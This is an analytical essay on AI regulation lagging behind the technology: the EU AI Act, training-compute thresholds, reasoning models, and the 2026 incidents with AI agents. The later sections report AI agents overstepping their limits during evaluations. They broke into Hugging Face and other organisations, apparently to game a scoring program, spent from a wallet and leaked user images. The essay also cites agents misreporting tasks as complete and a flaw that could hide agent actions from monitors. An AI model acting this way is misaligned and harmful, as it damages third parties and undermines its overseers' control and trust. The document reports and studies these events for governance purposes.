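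OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, on 30 November 2022, and many accounts blame it for upsetting the Act. Volpicelli's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (2023), published in Politico, reported that the chatbot was sending rulemakers "back to the drawing board". *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes policymakers as caught off guard. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*, however, argues that governments were already debating such systems. The dates support this, since the Slovenian text came out a year and a day before ChatGPT. The Council had recognised that general-purpose AI did not fit the Act but had not yet agreed what to do about it, somewhat like the Board of Trade officials who described the shortage of lifeboats in 1886. Legislators were probably surprised by how quickly the public took up the technology.

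Mass use of generative AI made the draft AI Act's approach to risk harder to defend. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argued that this approach was too limited for such systems. In a passage reprinted by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, they doubted that anyone could sort generative AI into high-risk and other categories, or predict its future risks. They also worried that private companies would decide how to divide up the risks.

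In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a different solution, which distinguished foundation models from other general-purpose AI and gave them their own obligations, according to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Late that year France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those obligations. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reports that they wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would have had to publish information about safety tests but would at first have faced no penalties for withholding it.

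Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The older rules, based on a system's purpose, still apply to high-risk systems.

The three governments were right that many harms depend on use. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly does no harm until an employer relies on it. But a fault in a model can carry over into every product built on it, and the companies that build those products often can't inspect the training or repair the fault. People can also misuse a model directly, with no company in between that has declared a purpose. The 2021 draft did not test for these hazards, so general-purpose models count as a new design class, even though the draft's rules remained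 useful for many of their uses.

### The code of practice and the guidelines

The Act's duties for models are broad. For example, the Act requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but has no test for whether the provider has done enough. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail, but they are late. Until a standard exists, a provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls the code a voluntary compliance mechanism in the "interim regulatory landscape". A provider that doesn't sign the code must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

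The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. Independent experts submitted it on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. On 18 July, the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* reports that the template for summarising training data followed on 24 July, nine days before providers had to use it. Companies had seen drafts but could not be sure of the final wording until the last few weeks.

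CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that, under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The Commission's April draft had set the threshold at 10^22, so it rose tenfold in three months, a change that would have been very hard to make in the Act itself. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) predicts that they will change further as the technology does.

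PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the code. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but it has to make its own case to the Commission that it does. Digital Magazin's *Neu* relays the Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

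The code is therefore stronger than IMO's guidance on parametric rolling, because a binding duty backs it. It is weaker than the FAA's ETOPS circular, because a provider doesn't need permission to release a model with systemic risk and only has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. Fear of a fine is the main pressure on providers to follow the code.

### When the duties and the fines began

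The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, so the duties were binding for a year before it could penalise breaches. It can now fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

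The length of the lag again depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Until the duties applied | Until fines were possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers GPT-3 to developers, 11 June 2020 | 5 years 1 month | 6 years 1 month |
| Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | 4 years 3 months | 5 years 3 months |
| Council's first text on general-purpose AI, 29 November 2021 | 3 years 8 months | 4 years 8 months |
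| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 2 years 8 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Act enters into force, 1 August 2024 | 1 year | 2 years |

Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the duties applied to it from the start. They don't apply to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, until August 2027.

This is fast compared with the nearly 28 years that container ships have gone without a binding test for parametric rolling. The EU was also lucky with the timing, because ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the Act and could add to the draft. If general-purpose AI had become popular in late 2024, they would have had to amend a finished law.

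The first of the three intervals used earlier, from entry into use to recognition, lasted at most about a year and a half, from GPT-3's entry into use to November 2021. Legislators adopted binding duties in 2024, and guidance on how to meet them came a year later. This reversed the order for ships and aircraft, where guidance came years before binding rules.

### Training compute as a first filter

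The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*).

American rules have set the threshold ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold and also counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

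New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version legislators passed in June 2025 added a second condition, that the training compute had cost more than $100 million, but later amendments brought the Act's terms close to California's.

| Rule | Training compute | Effect of crossing the line | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | The model generally counts as general-purpose | In use, not binding |
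| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | In force, number unchanged |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, more of them for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety and reporting duties for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

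Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage, though none of these links is perfect. But compute has practical advantages that better measures lack. A company can estimate it before training begins, so duties such as protecting the model from theft can start early. The data centre that rents out the chips can verify the figure without seeing trade secrets. A company that cuts compute to avoid the rules will normally end up with a worse model. Because compute costs money, the threshold also spares small firms.

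How much a training-compute threshold spares developers depends on the price of computation. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. The gap isn't surprising, because Heim and Koessler's estimate covers only the chips for the final training run, at a rental price they call optimistic.

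Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. They propose evaluating what models above the threshold can do and using the results to decide which safeguards the provider needs. A low threshold can work even if it catches many harmless models, because those models would only have to undergo an evaluation. A dangerous model below the threshold is a worse problem, since the filter would not trigger an evaluation.

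They also recommended counting only pre-training, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. The EU instead counts all the computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to a recital of the Act that they quote.

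### The objection from reasoning models

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force. A reasoning model works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this with additional reinforcement learning, and it then uses far more computation for each question than earlier models did. Computation used to answer questions is called inference, and none of the thresholds count the inference a model does for its users.

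Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens to break the whole approach. He offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The sum is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would still be well below both the European and the American thresholds. Under the rule, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would need about 27 times the usual inference to perform like one trained with 10^26.

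The factor of 0.7 is uncertain. Research Ord cites suggests that ten times the inference is often equivalent to between half and one order of magnitude more training compute, which puts the model in his example anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. Extra inference also helps much more with mathematics and programming than with tasks that need little deliberation. Many methods eventually stop improving with further computation, although OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model.

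The computation required also limits the problem. If each answer takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many users. That is reassuring about harms from mass use, but much less so about harms like cyberattacks, where someone might need only a few very good answers.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would not easily fix the problem, because the amount used depends on the user and the question. A regulator would have to govern how people use a model as well as which models exist. Ord suggests a two-part test that would cover models above 10^26 FLOP and smaller ones, perhaps from 10^24, whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and has fewer clear cutoffs.

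His objection is weaker when companies use inference during training. A developer can have a reasoning model produce thousands of worked solutions and then train the next model on the best of them. The European count includes the computation used to generate that data, so it misses the gain only when the computation happens after release.

### GPT-5 as a test

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) helps check the thresholds against real models. The research organisation, which tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models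 gone?*.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical example in round numbers, in which OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on its later training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training could give equal performance. At Heim and Koessler's prices, these budgets buy about 2.9 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The first model would be above the American threshold and the second below it, despite their equal performance. Both would be above the European threshold.

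Those budgets are invented, but another of Epoch AI's estimates supports the same conclusion. It found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models probably took less than about 6 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed them, while one of 10^25 would have caught any that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4.

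Training compute therefore failed as a way of ranking models but still worked as a first filter, provided the threshold was low enough. This supports the use that Heim and Koessler recommended, but not two of their assumptions. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly, but o1 appeared four months after their paper. They also thought that training after pre-training used too little compute to be worth counting. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand this later training tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months. The EU was therefore right to count later training as well as pre-training.

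The European rules have their own gap, which involves companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In Epoch AI's example, the reasoning training uses a tenth as much compute as the pre-training. A company could therefore greatly improve an openly available model with this training and still not count as the provider of a new model.

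In California the gap is probably smaller than it looks from the threshold alone, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained any model above 10^26. OpenAI would qualify through GPT-4.5 if that model crossed the threshold. But a developer must publish a report with a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon exhaust the easy gains from post-training. If so, the best models will again exceed 10^26 operations, and the American threshold will look more suitable than it did in 2025. But compute may become harder to measure. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, someone has to decide whether the compute used to train the large model counts towards the small one's total. The Act's recital includes generating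 synthetic data in the total but does not mention training the model that generates it.

### A better version that broke the measure

Reasoning models look more like a better version of an old design than a new class. A reasoning model that helps someone break into a computer network poses the same hazard as an earlier model that did so less well, and the Act's duties to evaluate models and reduce risks fit both. But the measure that decides who has those duties no longer works for the new models. Tonnage failed as a measure in the lifeboat rules in a similar way, and the remedy was to count people instead. The equivalent for AI would be to measure capabilities directly, which is much harder and usually cannot be done until the model exists.

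The hazard may be new in one respect. An evaluator who tests a model before release has to choose how much inference to allow, and a customer with more money may later use a thousand times as much. The evaluation can then be correct and still understate what the model can do. An engine's failure rate could also change in service, but airlines couldn't pay to multiply its power. So far this looks like a reason to test models with generous amounts of inference, not a reason to write a different kind of rule.

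Models have changed much faster than the rules. The Act took four years and three months to go from proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, just under two years after o1. Negotiators agreed the 10^25 threshold before any reasoning model was on the market, and it stayed the same throughout.

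Legislators had an opportunity to change it when they amended the Act in 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, about eight months after the Commission proposed it, which shows that the EU can amend the Act quickly when governments want to. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change those for general-purpose models. General-purpose models, which the 2021 draft could not classify, have had binding rules since August 2025, while most of the systems the draft was written for will not have them until December 2027 or later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for certain systems built on them.

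The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Article 51 still had the original number in late 2026. Leaving it unchanged is defensible for a first filter, because there are reasons to move it in either direction. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate it rises tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, which is a reason to raise it. More efficient training and greater use of inference make smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Keeping the same number does make the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold more important.

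*Beyond Training*, a survey published in September 2026, describes an emerging position among researchers that training-compute thresholds remain useful for initial screening but can't regulate AI on their own. It also finds that people who propose duties that apply after a model's release rarely engage with the engineers working out how to monitor or enforce them.

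## AI agents: incidents, voluntary measures and unfinished standards

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems without permission while the companies were training or testing them. Existing laws covered agents only as one kind of software among many. That March, *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven laws, guidelines and other texts and found no widely adopted, binding definition of an agent.

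### What the rules assume about a product

The EU's AI Act covers agents because it defines an AI system as software that can act with varying levels of autonomy and may change after release. But the Act's method comes from product safety law, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes several places where agents don't fit that method.

Product law is written for products that stay the same until someone changes them. The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system complies before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This works for software updates, which happen on a particular day. But an agent's behaviour can shift without an update, because it can store memories from one session to the next or start combining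 its tools in ways that nobody tried during testing.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. If an agent chooses among tools that the provider has documented and tested, nothing has been modified. If the provider lets the agent retrain itself on customers' data without having assessed this in advance, that may well be a modification. Gradual drift is the hardest case, because the provider may be unable to say when the agent left the range of behaviour that was tested. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on sale in the EU. They call this the current legal position, which was premature because the high-risk duties had not begun to apply, and legislators have since postponed them. Once the duties apply, the argument will be hard to rebut.

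The Act still sorts most systems by intended purpose, as the 2021 draft did. A company that sells a general agent platform doesn't know whether its customers will build anything high-risk. It can forbid high-risk uses and block them technically, or it can design the whole platform to the strictest requirements. According to Nannini and colleagues, a ban in the terms of service won't be enough if the platform makes the forbidden uses easy.

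Osmond and Jego go further and argue that the developer cannot foresee any of the steps an agent takes on the way to its goal. They also say that an agent's purpose is strictly bound by its instructions and tools. Both can be true in principle, because a designer can limit what an agent is able to do without predicting what it will do. An agent that summarises email, for example, needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The incidents of 2026 show how difficult it can be to enforce such limits.

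Another assumption is that someone can check the important properties before sale. Conventional software tests compare an output with a known correct answer, but an agent's result depends on a long chain of steps and on the websites and databases it encounters. Nannini and colleagues say that nobody has yet published validated methods for measuring drift in multi-agent systems. They also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that a task was complete when the computer they were working on showed otherwise. The FAA could regulate twin-engine aircraft by their engine shutdown rate because a stopped engine is unmistakable, whereas an agent that completes its task in a forbidden way may appear to have succeeded.

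Finally, the Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Osmond and Jego give the example of a customer who takes an openly available model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. The model and the agent then have different developers. Under the Act, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, so Osmond and Jego slightly overstate the problem when they say the Act has no clear way to assign responsibility here. But several companies in a chain could meet that condition at once, and it isn't always clear how many products there are, since an agent that directs three specialised agents could count as one system or four.

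Many agents will never be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Nannini and colleagues think the EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover it, but deals with security against attackers. If this reading is right, no European law requires a provider to show before sale that an ordinary office agent won't harm people in normal use.

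### The standards request and the new dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's broad duties for high-risk systems into tests. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that they missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission issued an updated request, M/613, with a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline. The others were still in development.

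More than 1,000 experts have contributed to the standards, which refer to one another. The draft on risk management alone drew over 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards must also cover fundamental rights, which European product standards had never done.

The drafts deal with agents in part. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to address what an agent may access, and the one on human oversight to address systems that act in many steps. They identify three risks that the programme leaves out:

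- agents that delegate work to other agents;
- memory that builds up between sessions and changes how an agent behaves;
- agents that connect to tools nobody listed when the provider assessed the system.

A company could therefore follow every standard and still have no agreed test for the features that make agents different.

ETSI, a third European standards body, is preparing a security standard for web browsers under the Cyber Resilience Act, and its working group agreed to leave out browsers with built-in agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that there was too little experience with these browsers and that the technology was changing too fast to standardise. Leaving them out is probably better than publishing a test that nobody could justify, but it means that the newest browsers will have the least specific requirements.

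The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in its 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the standards were not ready. The Act "defines the outcomes", according to a lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), while the standards were meant to set out how organisations should comply. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started.

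| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Parts of regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the countdown to the duties begin only once it had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates let companies plan, and late standards no longer delay the law automatically. But the duties may again take effect before the tests for compliance are ready.

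Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little of agents could criticize the delay in the same way, because the amendment moved the dates without settling how the rules apply to agents.

The amended Act also has a transitional rule that could greatly affect agents. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate treatment for systems intended for public authorities. Existing ships often get similar relief from new rules, but a surveyor can see whether someone has rebuilt a hull. A company could sell an agent in November 2027 and let its behaviour shift for years through stored memories and new tools.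 Whether that counts as a significant design change is close to the unanswered question about drift.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, although their providers already have binding duties. It points companies to the code of practice instead. Companies that follow the code do not get the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give them.

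### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious known incident, between 8 and 13 July, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on its live systems, though nobody had told them to break in or do so. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026), which draws on reports by OpenAI and the AI evaluation non-profit METR, says the agents were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks. METR's August report suggested that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

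Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led it to respond earlier.

OpenAI then began to review what its agents had done elsewhere. By late September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), and OpenAI said it had so far found nothing more severe than the Hugging Face attack. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish newspaper report, lists some of the other cases. Agents accessed websites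 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Department of Commerce. In June, they entered Australia's national health data portal. Agents also took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and copied them to outside hosting sites, and OpenAI could no longer tell which users to warn.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own systems and found unauthorised edits by agents linked to OpenAI and a failed attempt to break into a public note-taking tool. The edits were tests that readers never saw. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the agents also sent Wikimedia millions of automated queries, which may have caused an outage in May.

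The other companies blamed misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test and changed them. Meta attributed this to a mistake by Irregular, the outside firm running the test, and did not name the company affected.

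| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents' activity at Wikimedia | Possibly by May | October | Wikimedia |
| OpenAI agent spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | October or later | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
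| OpenAI research model gains internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The delays in the table may only appear to shrink from months to days. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), relaying an account in Fortune, describes OpenAI's public list of 19 incidents. The first dates from January, the last from 6 October, and most from May or June. OpenAI typically identified or published the incidents some months later. For instance, it found the June payment only in September.

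Suppose ten incidents happen every month and each takes four months to find. A list drawn up in October would show ten incidents for every month up to June and none afterwards. A reader might conclude that safeguards added in July had worked, although the incident rate hadn't changed. The same effect makes recent incidents look quick to detect, because the slow ones aren't on the list yet. Similarly, an average that leaves out unfinished rules understates regulatory lag.

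The list can't be used to calculate an incident rate either, because OpenAI has not said how many agent runs it reviewed to find those 19 incidents. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies' agents, since a company that searches 50 petabytes of records will find more incidents than one that doesn't search.

The record establishes that agents from several companies have exceeded their limits outside the laboratory, and that a developer can fail to notice for months. Those findings don't come only from the companies, since Hugging Face and Wikimedia had their own reasons to investigate and no reason to protect OpenAI. The companies' admissions are also fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but their explanations need more caution. "Misconfigured test environment" may be accurate, but it makes the problem sound like a clerical error, when the models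 still took harmful actions when they were able to.

The incidents also show a gap in timing, because the EU's high-risk duties apply to systems that a company sells or puts into service, and these agents were still in research or evaluation. Older safety standards could reasonably start with the finished product, since a ship can't damage a port while it is still being designed, but an AI agent can do damage while it is being tested.

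### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies responded first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again after the incident of 20 September, this time stopping all training, evaluation and other use in which its most capable models could operate tools, except work needed to fix the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, at most eleven days later. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. During the pause, it tightened security, blocked internet access and set teams of agents to look for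 ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before resuming.

This was a useful exercise, similar to the experiments that Wansley wants agencies to run during a temporary ban. But OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and decided when to restart. When the 787's batteries caught fire, the FAA grounded the aircraft, and Boeing had to satisfy the agency before the planes flew again. Outside approval is no guarantee, since the FAA had already misjudged those batteries once, but it at least means that the company losing money every day doesn't decide alone that the fault is fixed.

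Some outside checking has begun. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs.

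On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model is better evidence of restraint than a short pause, because the company gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival. It also shows that testing before release can catch at least some of this behaviour. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it was facing investigations that made another incident very damaging. OpenAI itself set the standard that the model failed, and nothing prevents it from releasing the model after all.

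### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and after release, partly to stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it independently, and a board committee would review the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

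The accord's advantage over the EU's high-risk rules is that it covers training, when most of the known incidents happened. Its weakness is enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", and that it doesn't seem to apply to the rest of the industry. The companies choose and pay the auditors.

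The signed page left the timetable open, but the companies and the administration added dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet. Because each company writes its own standards, it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether they are good than to check whether the company has hired an auditor.

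None of these dates is for a binding rule. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the end of September that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group created on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. The group is also considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies to account. By contrast, the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships came with a planned date of 2032 for its mandatory successor.

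The accord still has some pressure behind it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. Its chairman and Trump have both said that they will strictly enforce existing laws. This is close to Wu's recommendation that officials issue warnings while the facts are unclear. It could also give the accord some indirect force, since a company that breaks a public promise about safety may be open to a charge of deception. But the FTC would have to prove its case after the event, which would be hard if the promise was vague.

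### Guidance from public bodies

Public guidance on agents was already appearing before the summer. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles this work, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation deals with AI companies. In January 2026 NIST asked the public for information on agent security, including how to manage agents' identities and permissions, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's standards are voluntary unless another authority or a contract requires them. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, one of the eleven texts that Osmond and Jego compare, is also voluntary.

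Two European data protection authorities could go further because they already had a binding law to interpret. On 18 February 2026 the Spanish authority published 71 pages on how the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to agents. It adopted a rule of thumb that security engineers had developed. An agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight:

- process input from untrusted sources;
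- access sensitive data;
- take actions that affect people.

The authority also wants companies to keep an agent's memories of different users separate and delete them on a schedule. In the same month, its Dutch counterpart warned that organisations remain fully responsible for the agents they use.

The rule of thumb is one of the better attempts to describe the hazard itself, because it is easy to apply and doesn't depend on a model's size or stated purpose. It is incomplete, though, because human oversight can mean a person who approves hundreds of actions a day without reading them. The authority's powers also cover only personal data, so they don't extend to an agent that damages a company's servers without touching such data.

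| Measure | Date in 2026 | Force | Who checks | Date for a binding successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause | Announced 31 August | Company decision | The company | None |
| OpenAI's second pause | September to 1 October | Company decision | The company; outside reviewers had not verified repairs | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Reported 28 September | Company decision | The company | None |
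| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary | Auditors the companies hire, board committees | None |
| NIST's agent initiative | February | Voluntary | Nobody | None |
| Singapore's framework | In use by March | Voluntary | Nobody | None announced |
| Spanish guidance on agents | 18 February | Explains a binding law | Data protection authority | Not needed for personal data |
| EU standards under M/613 | First one in October | Optional way to meet binding duties | Depends on the type of system | Duties from December 2027 |

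The EU has set dates for binding duties but has few of the tests needed to define what those duties require of agents. In early 2026 its AI Office had also published no guidance on agents, and its help desk called its thinking on the subject "only preliminary". The American measures deal more directly with what went wrong in 2026, but they are not legally binding and no date has been set for making them so.

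The AI Office has since gained stronger powers. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus lets it investigate and inspect providers of certain systems built on general-purpose models, and fine them up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for as long as a breach continues. If an agent is one of those systems, the office could demand internal records that outsiders have so far seen only when a company chose to publish them.

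### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The value of the accord and the pauses depends on whether companies do what they say when nobody can compel them. Most of the available evidence concerns disclosure, which is easier to observe than conduct. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products that Nannini and colleagues cite, found that fewer than 20 per cent of developers published a formal safety policy and fewer than 10 per cent reported an external safety evaluation. These figures suggest that most companies disclose little when no law or public scandal forces them to. They don't measure broken promises, because many of these developers may never have promised to publish anything.

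On 16 September OpenAI published principles under which it would report its agents' misbehaviour even before it was sure how serious an incident was. On 25 September it publicly described the incident of 20 September, which fits that commitment well. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the commitment for older incidents. It had identified the June wallet payment and three other June cases by the end of September, but published them in October or later. A few weeks may be a reasonable time to warn the affected organisations and let them repair their systems. It may also be longer than the principles imply, and they don't appear to set a deadline.

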